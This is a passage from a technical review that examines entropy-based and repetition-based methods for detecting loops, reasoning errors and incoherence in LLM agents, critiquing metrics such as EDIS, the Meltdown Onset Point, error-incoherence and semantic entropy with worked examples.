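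These CodeGym runs had a limit of 30 turns, so they could not have shown a decline over hundreds of turns. The two findings may describe different kinds of loop, or the same process measured from different starting points. A terminal agent might spend a hundred turns running slightly different versions of one command before it runs two identical ones. Each near-copy in the history would make the next more predictable, so entropy would fall. This fall would come before the start of the loop if the loop is counted from the first exact repeat, but after it if the loop is counted from the first near-repeat.

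If this is right, the early warning is real, but a program that compares commands for similarity might give the same warning without access to log-probabilities. Either method would have to allow for near-repeats, which are also common in good work. With full histories, 47% of Qwen3-8B's calls in *DeLoop* were near-duplicates, meaning they used the same tool with slightly different arguments or got the same result from different arguments. Runs that contained them were somewhat more likely to succeed.

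The fall in entropy may also come from routine parts of each command. As an agent settles into a format, the tokens for file paths and standard options become almost certain, while its choice of what to try next may be as uncertain as before. Average entropy over the action's tokens would then fall even though the agent was no closer to a loop.

Anyone with the logs of such runs could test these explanations by aligning the looping runs at their first near-repeat and comparing each with loop-free runs on similar tasks at the same turn and context length. If entropy fell before the first near-repeat, and fell further than in the matched runs, the drop would be a precursor of looping. They could also compute entropy separately for the tokens that distinguish one command from another.

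### Counting identical calls

Counting repeated tool calls is a simple alternative to measuring entropy. The open-source coding agent Crush does this in a short file called *loop_detection.go*. For each step, the program combines the tool's name, input and output into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. It reports a loop if any hash appears more than five times in the last ten steps. This method needs no token probabilities, so it works with any model provider. The hash excludes the agent's reasoning, so the program could still catch the shopping agent's repeated click even though its explanations changed, provided that the site returned the same output each time.

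The table applies the rule to some patterns that could fill a ten-step window.

| Last ten steps | Most copies of one fingerprint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same failing call | 10 | Detected |
| A fruitless search, reworded each time | 1 | Missed |
| Two fruitless calls in alternation | 5 | Missed |
| A repeated cycle of three fruitless calls | 4 | Missed |
| A failing call whose error message includes the time | 1 | Missed |
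| Checking on a build that is still "running" | 10 | False alarm |
| Checking on a build that reports its progress | 1 | Correctly ignored |

Lowering the threshold to four copies would catch two alternating calls, and also the cycle of three if one of its calls appeared four times in the window. It would also raise more false alarms. A better fix is probably to fingerprint sequences of two or three steps as well as single steps. In *DeLoop*, alternation occurred in only about 3% of Qwen3-8B's tasks with full histories, but the odds of failure were about three times as high in those tasks as in the others. For exact repeats, the odds ratio was 1.6.

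Longer cycles also occur. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had GPT-4o try to open a simulated mechanical puzzle with four interlocking parts. The model often moved several parts in order and later repeated the whole sequence, so they counted any sequence of at least three actions that appeared twice in one attempt as a loop. Conditions with more loops had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.69. When the simulator misreported the outcome of 40% of moves, loops became about a quarter less common and the success rate nearly tripled from 23%. The random errors may have interrupted the model's loops, but they also changed the rest of its behaviour.

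Including the output in the fingerprint prevents many false alarms, because a repeated call is often a sensible check on something that has changed. About 30% of the repeated calls that Qwen3-8B made under summarisation in *DeLoop* returned new information. A detector that compared only the tool and its input would have treated all of those as loops. Waiting for a slow build is harder to distinguish from a loop, because the output may be the same every time even though checking again is correct. Entropy probably wouldn't distinguish them either, since it should also be low when a model is correctly waiting. The harness could instead exempt tools meant for waiting, or raise an alarm only after a time limit.

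A count also can't warn of repetition before it starts. *loop_detection.go* needs six matching steps and reports nothing before a run's tenth step. That delay matters little in a run of several hundred turns, but in a shorter run the loop may be over by then. Entropy could be worth adding if it changed early enough to save those turns, or if it detected the reworded and alternating calls that a count misses. The second seems plausible, since a pattern can become predictable to the model without any two calls being identical.

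### Loops written into the harness

Some loops are caused by the agent program's code rather than by the model. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for programs whose code can keep calling a model or tool without any effective limit. They built a static analyser, which inspects source code without running it, and used it to check 6,549 agent projects. It reported 74 possible failures, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects. The true number may be higher, since the reviewers checked only what the analyser had reported.

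In the open-source project bisheng, a function calls a language model in a loop. If the model outputs a web search request, the function adds the request and a tool message to the history and calls the model again. This repeats for as long as the model outputs tool requests. The code has a break statement, but it ends only the inner loop over individual tool requests, not the outer loop that calls the model. Because the code doesn't limit the number of calls or the running time, one user request could keep the program running and the history growing indefinitely.

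Many agent frameworks provide limits on turns or iterations, but Hou and colleagues point out that developers sometimes leave them out or put them around a part of the program that doesn't contain the loop. Output entropy is a poor way to detect this fault, because the model may respond sensibly, and with ordinary entropy, to every prompt while the program never stops sending new ones. A fixed limit on the number of model calls would end the loop regardless of entropy.

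## Entropy spikes in written reasoning

Loops are mainly a problem of low entropy. The other half of the hypothesis is that entropy rises when reasoning goes wrong. This is plausible because a model that can't identify the right step spreads its probability over several, as in the earlier example with five indistinguishable options.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across tokens, regardless of what the tokens mean. Suppose a model is about to state a conclusion and gives "so", "therefore" and "hence" a probability of one third each. The entropy is 1.58 bits, even though the argument is the same whichever word comes next. If the model instead splits its probability evenly between a plus sign and a minus sign, and the wrong one would ruin the calculation, the entropy is only 1 bit. Any threshold low enough to flag the choice of sign would also flag the synonyms. Entropy can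 also be high because several approaches would work, as when a geometry problem has one solution with coordinates and another with similar triangles.

### Forking tokens and windows

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* calls high-entropy words such as "however" and "suppose" forking tokens, because the reasoning can branch there. It also tested their importance in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. According to the summary in *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), training on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked at least as well as training on all of them. Forking tokens are therefore a normal part of successful reasoning. If they make up a fifth of all tokens, a sound solution of 1,000 tokens has about 200 of them.

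One way to reduce false alarms is to look for uncertainty that lasts. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, a method for training models that reason about images and text, averaged entropy over w consecutive tokens:

H̄_t = (1/w) (H_t + H_{t+1} + … + H_{t+w−1})

They then measured how well this average picked out tokens at turning points in the reasoning, such as "assume" and "conclude". Windows of 4 to 8 tokens worked best. Single-token entropy also picked up punctuation and parts of formulas, while windows of 16 or 32 tokens included too much routine text.

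Averaging entropy over a window gives more weight to a long hesitation than to a single spike. One token at 3 nats among tokens at zero has a higher peak than six consecutive tokens at 1 nat each, but the average over eight tokens is 0.38 nats for the spike and 0.75 for the longer hesitation. This makes windows better at locating decisions. The test didn't measure whether the decisions were wrong, so it doesn't show that windows are better at finding errors.

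Chen and colleagues also found that the meaning of high entropy depends on the problem's difficulty. They counted reasoning words whose entropy was in the top 5%. On easy problems, which the model solved in at least six of eight attempts, correct responses contained fewer of these words than incorrect ones. On hard problems, which it solved at most twice, correct responses contained more. An alarm tuned on easy tasks could therefore go off mostly on successful attempts at hard ones.

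### Counting spikes with EDIS

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, argue that the way entropy changes during a response is more informative than its average. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score counts two kinds of spike in the sequence of token entropies H_1 to H_T. A burst spike occurs when entropy is more than 1.36 higher than it was w tokens earlier. A rebound spike, which they also call a peak-valley spike, occurs when entropy is more than 1.33 above its lowest earlier value in the response. In symbols:

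S_burst = the number of positions t where H_{t+w} − H_t > 1.36

S_rebound = the number of positions t where H_t − min_{s<t} H_s > 1.33

EDIS = ½ (S_burst + S_rebound) × (1 + Var(H))

Var(H) is the variance of entropy across the response. The paper gives no value for w, which makes the score harder to reproduce.

Suppose w is 2 and six tokens have entropies of 0.9, 0, 0.1, 1.5, 0 and 1.6. The fourth token is a burst spike because it is 1.5 above the second. The sixth is not, because it is only 0.1 above the fourth. Both are rebound spikes, since the lowest earlier value is zero. The average of the two counts, one burst spike and two rebound spikes, is 1.5. The variance of the entropies is 0.47, so EDIS is 1.5 × (1 + 0.47), or 2.2.

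The paper describes a burst as a steady rise in confusion and a rebound as false confidence followed by doubt, but its formulas are less specific. The burst rule compares only two positions, so one uncertain token can satisfy it. The minimum in the rebound rule can never rise. Since about half of all tokens have almost no entropy, the minimum will usually be near zero after a few tokens, and from then on the rule counts tokens with entropy above about 1.33. If the unit is nats, that threshold is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice among four tokens.

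The main test used 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, to four problem sets ranging from grade-school exercises to AIME. EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804 for telling incorrect responses from correct ones, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. Of the 10% of responses with the lowest EDIS scores, 91.1% were correct, compared with 61.0% of the 10% with the lowest mean entropy. The test excluded responses that never gave an answer, which probably include many of the breakdowns that an agent alarm is meant to catch.

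Some of EDIS's advantage may come from response length. EDIS adds up spikes without dividing by the number of tokens, so a longer response tends to score higher even if its spikes are no more frequent. The paper doesn't report how well length alone predicts errors. Pooling easy and hard problem sets could also help EDIS, because a score that only separated hard problems from easy ones could still do well.

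In this test, the researchers generated 128 responses per problem and kept the eight with the lowest EDIS. Choosing among responses to the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but not the effect of length.

| Model | Average accuracy without selection | Average accuracy of the selected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 40.9% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.8% | 62.2% |

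EDIS therefore contains information about individual responses, but the gain was small for the model that was best to begin with. Its advantage over mean entropy also depends on temperature. When Zhu, Wu and colleagues used each score to weight votes among answers at temperature 1.0, mean entropy did at least as well as EDIS in 15 of 25 comparisons.

The paper's most striking figures come from a single pair of responses, chosen as an illustration.

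| | Correct response | Incorrect response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined spike count | 7.0 | 51.5 | 7.4 |
| EDIS | 7.9 | 110.8 | 14.0 |
| Mean entropy | 0.16 | 0.57 | 3.6 |

The incorrect response contains stray Thai characters and fragments such as "cheduler", so a reader would notice the breakdown without any score. The ratios are also weak evidence of which score is the better detector, because squaring mean entropy would raise its ratio from 3.6 to about 12.7 without changing how it ranks any two responses. Across many responses, the gap is much smaller. When the researchers defined a spike more simply, as a jump of more than 0.7 between neighbouring tokens, they found 1.7 times as many spikes in incorrect responses as in correct ones for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 3.6 times as many for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

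EDIS has no length correction, so spikes keep adding up and even a sound agent run will cross any fixed threshold if it continues for long enough. Counting spikes per thousand tokens, or only within a recent window, would avoid this, but that score would need to be tested separately. Zhu, Wu and colleagues also say that the thresholds need to be recalibrated for each new model.

### Entropy where a solution goes wrong

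EDIS scores whole responses, so it can't show whether entropy rises at the mistake. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where each solution failed. They split DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's solutions to AMC and AIME competition problems into segments at blank lines. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment was valid, with human checks. The researchers defined a failure onset as an invalid segment that follows a valid one.

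More than 85% of the onsets came in the first 30% of the solution. Average entropy was sharply higher in the onset segment than in the segments around it, and invalid segments had higher entropy overall than valid ones (p < 0.001). The low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the difference could still be too small to base an alarm on. The paper shows the size of these differences only in plots.

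The spike at onset is also an average over known failures, so it doesn't show how often sound segments have similar spikes. Suppose a solution has 100 segments and one failure onset, and that an alarm catches 80% of onsets but also goes off on 10% of sound segments. The alarm would produce about ten false alarms per solution, and only about 7% of all its alarms would mark the onset.

If an entropy monitor misses an error when it first occurs, the error may be hard to catch later because the steps that follow may look ordinary. After the mistake, the model usually reasoned consistently from the wrong step, and 43.5% of trajectories had only one invalid segment. Catching the mistake early could be worthwhile. When the researchers restarted failed solutions from the last valid segment, more than 20% had at least one new continuation that reached the correct answer.

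Incorrect solutions also had many more segments than correct ones. This strengthens the suspicion that EDIS partly measures length.

GUARD, a runtime method based on the paper's findings, checks the entropy of the first token after each blank line. If it is above a chosen percentile of all earlier values in the response, GUARD generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. Using a percentile lets the entropy threshold adapt to each response. However, a paragraph can naturally begin in many ways, so harmless choices of wording will probably trigger GUARD often. Choosing the lowest entropy could also favour a continuation that repeats earlier text.

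### Falling entropy in correct solutions

If wrong steps raise entropy, entropy might fall as a correct solution progresses. Jiang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect responses to the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They smoothed each response's entropy curve, rescaled the curves to the same length, and averaged them over 16 random samples of the data. After an initial period of exploration, entropy fell more sharply in correct responses than in incorrect ones. In their single-problem example, entropy stayed high throughout the incorrect response. The paper gives no effect size or AUROC for the difference, so the result is evidence of a tendency but doesn't show how well the trend would identify failures.

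Jiang and colleagues separately claim that correct responses have more frequent and larger entropy drops from one token to the next. A sequence that starts and ends at similar values must rise about as much as it falls, so more drops also mean more rises. In the researchers' own check on grade-school problems, the total rise and the total drop were almost equal. If correct responses had more token-level drops, they would also tend to have more spikes, contrary to *EDIS*. The smoothed curves don't conflict with *EDIS*, since a response can have few spikes and still become steadily more certain.

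The researchers used the drops as a training reward, but only for responses with a correct final answer. They warn that a drop alone is not evidence of a valid step. This matters for an alarm because it has to work before anyone knows whether the final answer is correct. Entropy also falls in a loop, so a monitor that treated every drop as progress would classify a looping run as healthy.

### Wrong answers with low entropy

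*AlphaDiana* provides direct evidence of confident failure in larger models. It measured entropy in runs by Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and other expert questions. The low-entropy wrong runs mentioned earlier occurred both in the OpenCode harness and when the models answered in a single response without tools, so tool use can't be the only cause.

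Repetition doesn't fully explain the pattern either. On one of the benchmarks, a model labelled 36.8% of incorrect OpenCode runs and 39.4% of incorrect ZeroClaw runs as repetitive, although incorrect runs under ZeroClaw had higher entropy than correct ones. These percentages include runs by a third model, so the comparison is only rough.

In both correct and incorrect runs, entropy often fell in the text after a tool result. This is compatible with the earlier finding that entropy rises sharply right after a tool call, since it can then fall as the model works through the result. A fall shows that the model has become more certain about what to write, but the tool result may have made it certain of something wrong. For example, a Python script that calculates the wrong quantity still returns a definite number, which the model can then report with great confidence.

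*AlphaDiana* computed entropy from only the most likely tokens at each position, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This leaves out any uncertainty spread over less likely tokens, so some of the low-entropy runs may have had higher entropy than reported.

Low entropy and spikes can also occur in the same response. In *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to questions about images. In a sample of 2,000 questions, average entropy was higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones at every stage of the response. They then analysed another 1,228 responses, 763 of which contained hallucinations (claims the image didn't support).

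| Measure | Correct responses | Hallucinated responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest low-entropy stretch | 17.6 | 21.4 | 22% longer |
| Share of steps with a spike | 8.5% | 10.1% | 19% more |
| Largest rise between neighbouring tokens | 1.76 | 1.97 | 12% larger |

All three differences are highly statistically significant but modest. Over 100 tokens, a hallucinated response would have about ten spikes and a correct one between eight and nine, so a single spike is almost no evidence of hallucination. The longest stretch and the largest rise tend to increase with response length, and the paper doesn't report correcting for this.

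The gap is much larger at the point where a hallucination starts. Entropy rose by 0.245 on average at the first hallucinated token, compared with 0.012 at random points in correct responses. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because a hallucination starts where the model makes a new claim, while a random point often falls in the middle of a word or a fixed phrase. Comparing the start of hallucinations with the start of correct claims would show how much of the rise comes from the error.

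### Which summaries are useful

The table below shows how a summary can hide a problem or suggest one that isn't there. In these invented traces, every token has an entropy of either 0 or 2 nats, and a sound trace has one 2-nat token in every 20.

| Trace | Mean | Maximum | Spike count | Highest 8-token average | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, 1,000 tokens | 0.10 | 2 | 50 | 0.25 | Flat |
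| Sound, 2,000 tokens | 0.10 | 2 | 100 | 0.25 | Flat |
| One long hesitation, with five extra high tokens in a row | 0.11 | 2 | 55 | 1.25 | Flat |
| A loop from halfway, with no high tokens after it starts | 0.05 | 2 | 25 | 0.25 | Falling |

The maximum token entropy is the least useful measure, because almost any long response contains a very uncertain token. The mean is informative within a fixed setting, but whether incorrect responses have a higher or lower mean depends on the setting. Their mean was higher in *EDIS* and lower in the image study, and in *AlphaDiana* the direction depended on the harness.

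Spike counts have the best measured result of these summaries, an AUROC of 0.804, but it comes from a small mathematics model, and the count grows with response length. Spikes per token would be a fairer measure, and its baseline would have to come from tasks of similar difficulty. A steady decline in entropy is as consistent with a loop or a confident mistake as with progress towards a solution. Entropy that stays high late in a response is probably better evidence of a problem than a decline is of progress.

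A short-window average of entropy looks most promising for locating a possible mistake. It rises clearly in the trace with one long stretch of high entropy, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found a similar local rise at real failures. But the average can rise in the same way at a point with several valid next steps, and none of these studies reports how many healthy runs a window-based alarm would interrupt.

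## Disordered tool use and the Meltdown Onset Point

An agent that has lost track of its task may jump from tool to tool without a plan. Khanal and colleagues try to detect this with tool-call entropy, which depends only on how often the agent has recently used each tool. Their Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which the agent's recent tool use becomes too varied.

### What the threshold means

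At each step t, the method computes H(t), the tool-call entropy of the last w calls. The alarm goes off at the first step that meets both of these conditions:

H(t) > θ

H(t) − H(t − w) > δ

Khanal and colleagues set w to 5, θ to 1.711 bits and δ to 0. Entropy must therefore exceed 1.711 bits and be higher than it was five calls earlier.

Five calls can divide among tools in only seven ways, so the entropy has only seven possible values.

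| Calls per tool | Different tools | Entropy (bits) | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 2 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 2.32 | Yes |

For counts of 2, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.46, or 1.52 bits. No five-call window can have an entropy between 1.52 and 1.92 bits, so any threshold in that gap would produce the same alarms. In effect, the rule raises an alarm when the last five calls include at least four different tools.

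A repeated call therefore can't set off the alarm, although Khanal and colleagues count looping as a sign of meltdown. Their harness handles exact loops separately, with a repeat counter that aborts a run if the same tool and arguments appear three times within six steps.

The rule also misses the paper's own example of disorganised tool use: read, write, read, search, read, write. The sequence uses only three tools, and its two five-call windows have entropies of 1.37 and 1.52 bits, both below the threshold.

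The second condition requires a spike in entropy, not just a high level, and is meant to separate a sudden breakdown from ordinary exploration. With δ at zero, it has almost no effect, because when entropy first crosses the threshold, every earlier window was below it, so entropy must have risen. The condition can matter only near the start of a run, when there is no full earlier window for comparison.

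### The best models set off the most alarms

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four equal groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, one of which added a notepad. This produced 23,392 completed runs. The agents had seven basic tools for reading files, writing files, listing directories, running commands, searching the web, fetching pages and finishing the task.

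The table gives the results for the longest tasks in the harness without the notepad.

| Model | Runs with an alarm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 19% | 79.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4% | 79.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0% | 66.7% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0% | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0% | 8.1% |
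| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 8.1% |

Khanal and colleagues call this pattern a paradox because the two models with the most alarms were among the best performers. Missed failures are just as serious a problem for an alarm, and Mistral Nemo and Llama 3.1 8B failed more than nine in ten of these tasks without setting it off. Across all ten models, the alarm went off in about 3.6% of runs, and about 48% of runs failed. Even if every alarm had come from a failed run, the alarm would have flagged less than 8% of the failures.

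Many of those failures were probably not meltdowns, so the alarm could still be good at finding the ones that were. To check this, someone would have to label runs by hand and measure precision (the share of alarms that are real meltdowns) and recall (the share of meltdowns that the alarm catches). The paper describes a plan to label 50 runs and choose the thresholds that best match the labels, but it leaves the labelling to future work, and its table of precision and recall is empty. The planned search would not have included 1.711 or 0, which came from an automatic calibration on 1,590 runs of short tasks. The paper doesn't explain this calibration.

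### Spiralling strategies or varied work

Khanal and colleagues attribute the paradox to stronger models trying complex strategies, which usually work but sometimes end in disordered tool use. Weaker models follow simple routines that never finish the task but also never produce a spike in entropy.

One part of this explanation conflicts with the formula. The paper's examples of spiralling include calling one tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments, but the formula ignores arguments, so such calls lower the entropy. The other example, exploring dead ends, could raise it if the agent used many tools along the way. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) provides some independent support for a link between breakdowns and exploration, though it uses "meltdown" to mean harmful behaviour, which it found in some runs after errors in the agent's environment. Runs with meltdowns were longer than other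 runs, after adjusting for how many steps the same agent normally needed for the same task. But a long run need not use many tools, and a loop can also make a run long.

A simpler explanation is that the alarm detects varied, competent work. Suppose an agent has to add a login system to a web application. It lists the files, reads one, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again. These five calls use four tools and have an entropy of 1.92 bits, which would set off the alarm if the preceding calls had been less varied. A weak model that reads one file after another and then gives up would not set it off.

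In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, Arigbabu (2026) reports that an agent that writes study plans completed all six of its runs with a high tool entropy of 2 bits, the value for four tools used equally often. This entropy was calculated over a whole run with a fixed procedure, not over a sliding window, so the result doesn't directly test the alarm. Arigbabu treats tool entropy as a description of behaviour, neither good nor bad. A sudden rise might be worth investigating, for example, on tasks that normally need only one search tool.

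Run length probably also contributes. A run of six calls contains two five-call windows and a run of 25 contains 21, so the longer run has more chances to cross the threshold. Weak models may have had fewer chances because their runs ended early. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, since DeepSeek V3's alarm rate was 10% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes and 5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. Habits also differ between models, as Kimi K2.5 matched DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks with about a fifth of the alarms.

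The simpler explanation fits the formula better, but comparing models can't settle the question. DeepSeek V3 failed 20% of the longest tasks and set off the alarm in 19% of runs, so the alarms could have caught nearly all its failures or none of them. At least some of the flagged runs earned partial credit, because DeepSeek V3 averaged 0.87 out of 1 on these tasks when partial credit was counted. Even if every unflagged run had earned full credit, the flagged runs would have averaged about 0.3.

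It would be useful to compare flagged and unflagged runs of the same model on the same tasks, and the logs that Khanal and colleagues have released should make this possible. If flagged runs failed more often, the alarm would have some value for strong models despite the paradox. Khanal and colleagues recommend responding to an alarm by restarting from a saved checkpoint with a fresh context instead of abandoning the task, but they have not yet tested whether this helps.

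### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Variety of tools within a run is a poor stand-in for incoherence. Another approach is to run the agent many times on one task and see whether it fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same across runs, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are almost entirely inconsistent.

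For coding agents, they used 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported problem in real software and unit tests check the result. Each model attempted every task 30 times. A test that passes scores 1, and one that fails scores 0. If a test passes in a share p of the runs, the formulas simplify to:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing variance by error leaves p, so the error-incoherence of a single test is its pass rate. A test that passes in 27 of 30 runs has an error of 0.1 and an error-incoherence of 0.9. A test that passes in 3 of 30 runs has an error of 0.9 and an error-incoherence of 0.1, although the variance is 0.09 in both cases. A high value can therefore mean that the model usually succeeds and its few failures are irregular. Much as in the paradox above, a stronger model can look more disordered because it doesn't fail every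 time.

With several tests, error-incoherence also depends on how failures are spread across them. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another has an average score of 50% and an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same average score but an error-incoherence of 0.5.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, and found that error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the agents took more actions. Because harder tasks tend to take more actions, they also split each task's runs at the median number of actions. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, but similar average scores, so pass rates alone don't explain the difference. On a general-knowledge test, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose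 as model size increased.

One objection is that longer reasoning may lead to more varied errors because of the questions rather than the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that on many multiple-choice questions, a long argument could plausibly support more of the options than a short one. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't remove this effect. The objection applies less directly to coding, where there is no short list of options.

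The measure's name also caused confusion. RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors agreed in reply that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and said they hadn't studied whether errors within a single transcript are consistent. This matters for detecting meltdowns because they happen within a single run. An agent that falls into the same loop in all 30 attempts and never passes a test has an error-incoherence of zero.

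Error-incoherence can't serve as a runtime warning because it requires many runs and a known correct result. We can measure disagreement between runs without knowing the answer. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching for and combining facts. Mehta reports only the best measure of disagreement for each model, which predicted wrong majority answers with AUROCs ranging from 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are therefore probably somewhat optimistic.

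Consistent errors limit this approach. In 61% of the cases where Claude's majority answer was wrong, its ten runs followed at most two sequences of actions, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. An alarm based on disagreement between runs would miss most of those errors, and the problem is worse for Claude, the more consistent model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates disagreement over the order of tools from disagreement over their arguments, which tool-call entropy ignores.

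In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict, from a single run, how much two independent continuations from the current point would differ. A language model compares the two actions at each future step and assigns 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. The network's score is the expected total of these values, with later steps counting for less. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, two continuations that are equivalent at the first step, contradictory at the second and unclear at the third contribute 0 + 0.9 + 0.405, or about 1.3.

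Once trained, the network needs only one quick calculation per turn, so it could run alongside an agent. Abichandani and colleagues tested it as a training reward, and it made agents' progress more consistent in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. They didn't test it as an alarm. The network would also give a low score to an agent certain to fail the same way every time.

### Structural drift between messages

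Incoherence could also mean that an agent's actions no longer depend on what it has just learned. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, propose two measures of whether successive messages are still connected. Closure asks whether the message that one part of a system sends is the message that the next part receives, allowing for intended changes such as summarising. Contribution asks how much a message helps to predict the reply, given the message before it:

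contribution = 1 − H(S′ | S, A) / H(S′ | S)

Here S is the earlier message, A is the response to it, and S′ is the message that follows. H(S′ | S) is the uncertainty about S′ when only S is known, and H(S′ | S, A) is the uncertainty about S′ when both S and A are known.

For a coding agent, S could be a command to run the tests, A the test result, and S′ the agent's next action. Suppose the agent edits the code half the time and finishes the task the other half, which gives 1 bit of uncertainty. If it edits after every failed test and finishes after every pass, the result removes all the uncertainty and contribution is 1. If it ignores the result, contribution is 0. Tool-call entropy could be the same in both cases, so contribution is closer to what Khanal and colleagues mean by losing a coherent strategy.

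Most of the evidence so far comes from conversations involving people. Hafez and colleagues analysed 2,171 dialogues between people, 58 between a person and a language model, and only eight between two models. They sorted messages into two to four broad groups and used those groups to measure contribution. When they replaced each response with one from another turn, contribution typically fell by 87% to 92%, so the measure depends on which messages belong together. But all 58 human–model conversations involved the same person, and the researchers could distinguish contribution from chance in only 25 for one side and 36 for the other.

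The paper includes no test of whether either measure detects a fault. In all three sets of dialogues, each message arrived exactly as sent, so closure held automatically. The paper reports no alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay. Contribution needs long records. In simulations, the method detected a real effect 14% to 24% of the time with 23 to 39 transitions between messages, and 84% of the time with 250. DeepSeek V3's alarms on the longest tasks came at a median of step 17, when there would be too little data to measure contribution.

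Exact loops are a further problem because the agent always makes the same next call, which leaves no uncertainty for the result to remove, and the formula divides zero by zero. Hafez and colleagues treat contribution as undefined in that case, so a monitor would still need a repeat counter to detect these loops.

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a broader index for multi-agent systems that combines measures such as agreement between agents, stability of output length and how often people have to intervene. Each window covers 50 interactions, and the index signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row. This may suit a system that runs for weeks, but many single runs would end before the first window was full. Because the index counts human interventions, it also partly measures problems that people have already noticed.

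## Semantic entropy and disagreement between sampled answers

Comparing ten complete runs of an agent takes a lot of compute. Researchers who study question answering apply the same idea on a smaller scale by asking a model one question several times and checking whether its answers agree. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers disagree in meaning.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy because one meaning can have many wordings, which makes a model look less certain than it is. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94 nats. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats.

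### How the calculation works

The software samples several answers and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true, the other must be too. "It launched on 1 October 1998" entails "It launched in 1998", but the reverse doesn't hold, so these answers go into separate groups. A language model classifies entailment, and its input includes the question because "Paris" by itself doesn't state anything. Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier against 300 hand-labelled outputs and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia and 95.5% accurate on questions about a passage.

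The last step adds up the probabilities of the answers s in each group c and computes the entropy over groups:

p(c) = Σ p(s), for all s in c

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers look unlikely even when the model is confident. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by using the average log-probability per token, and they rescale the probabilities of the groups of answers with the same meaning so that they sum to one. Their discrete version uses each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability, so it works with providers that withhold log-probabilities.

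Suppose a model answers a question about the year a bridge opened ten times. Seven answers say 1932, two say 1933 and one says 1923. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.360 + 0.464 + 0.332

or about 1.16 bits. If all ten answers used different words, the entropy over exact wordings would be 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers, whatever years they gave.

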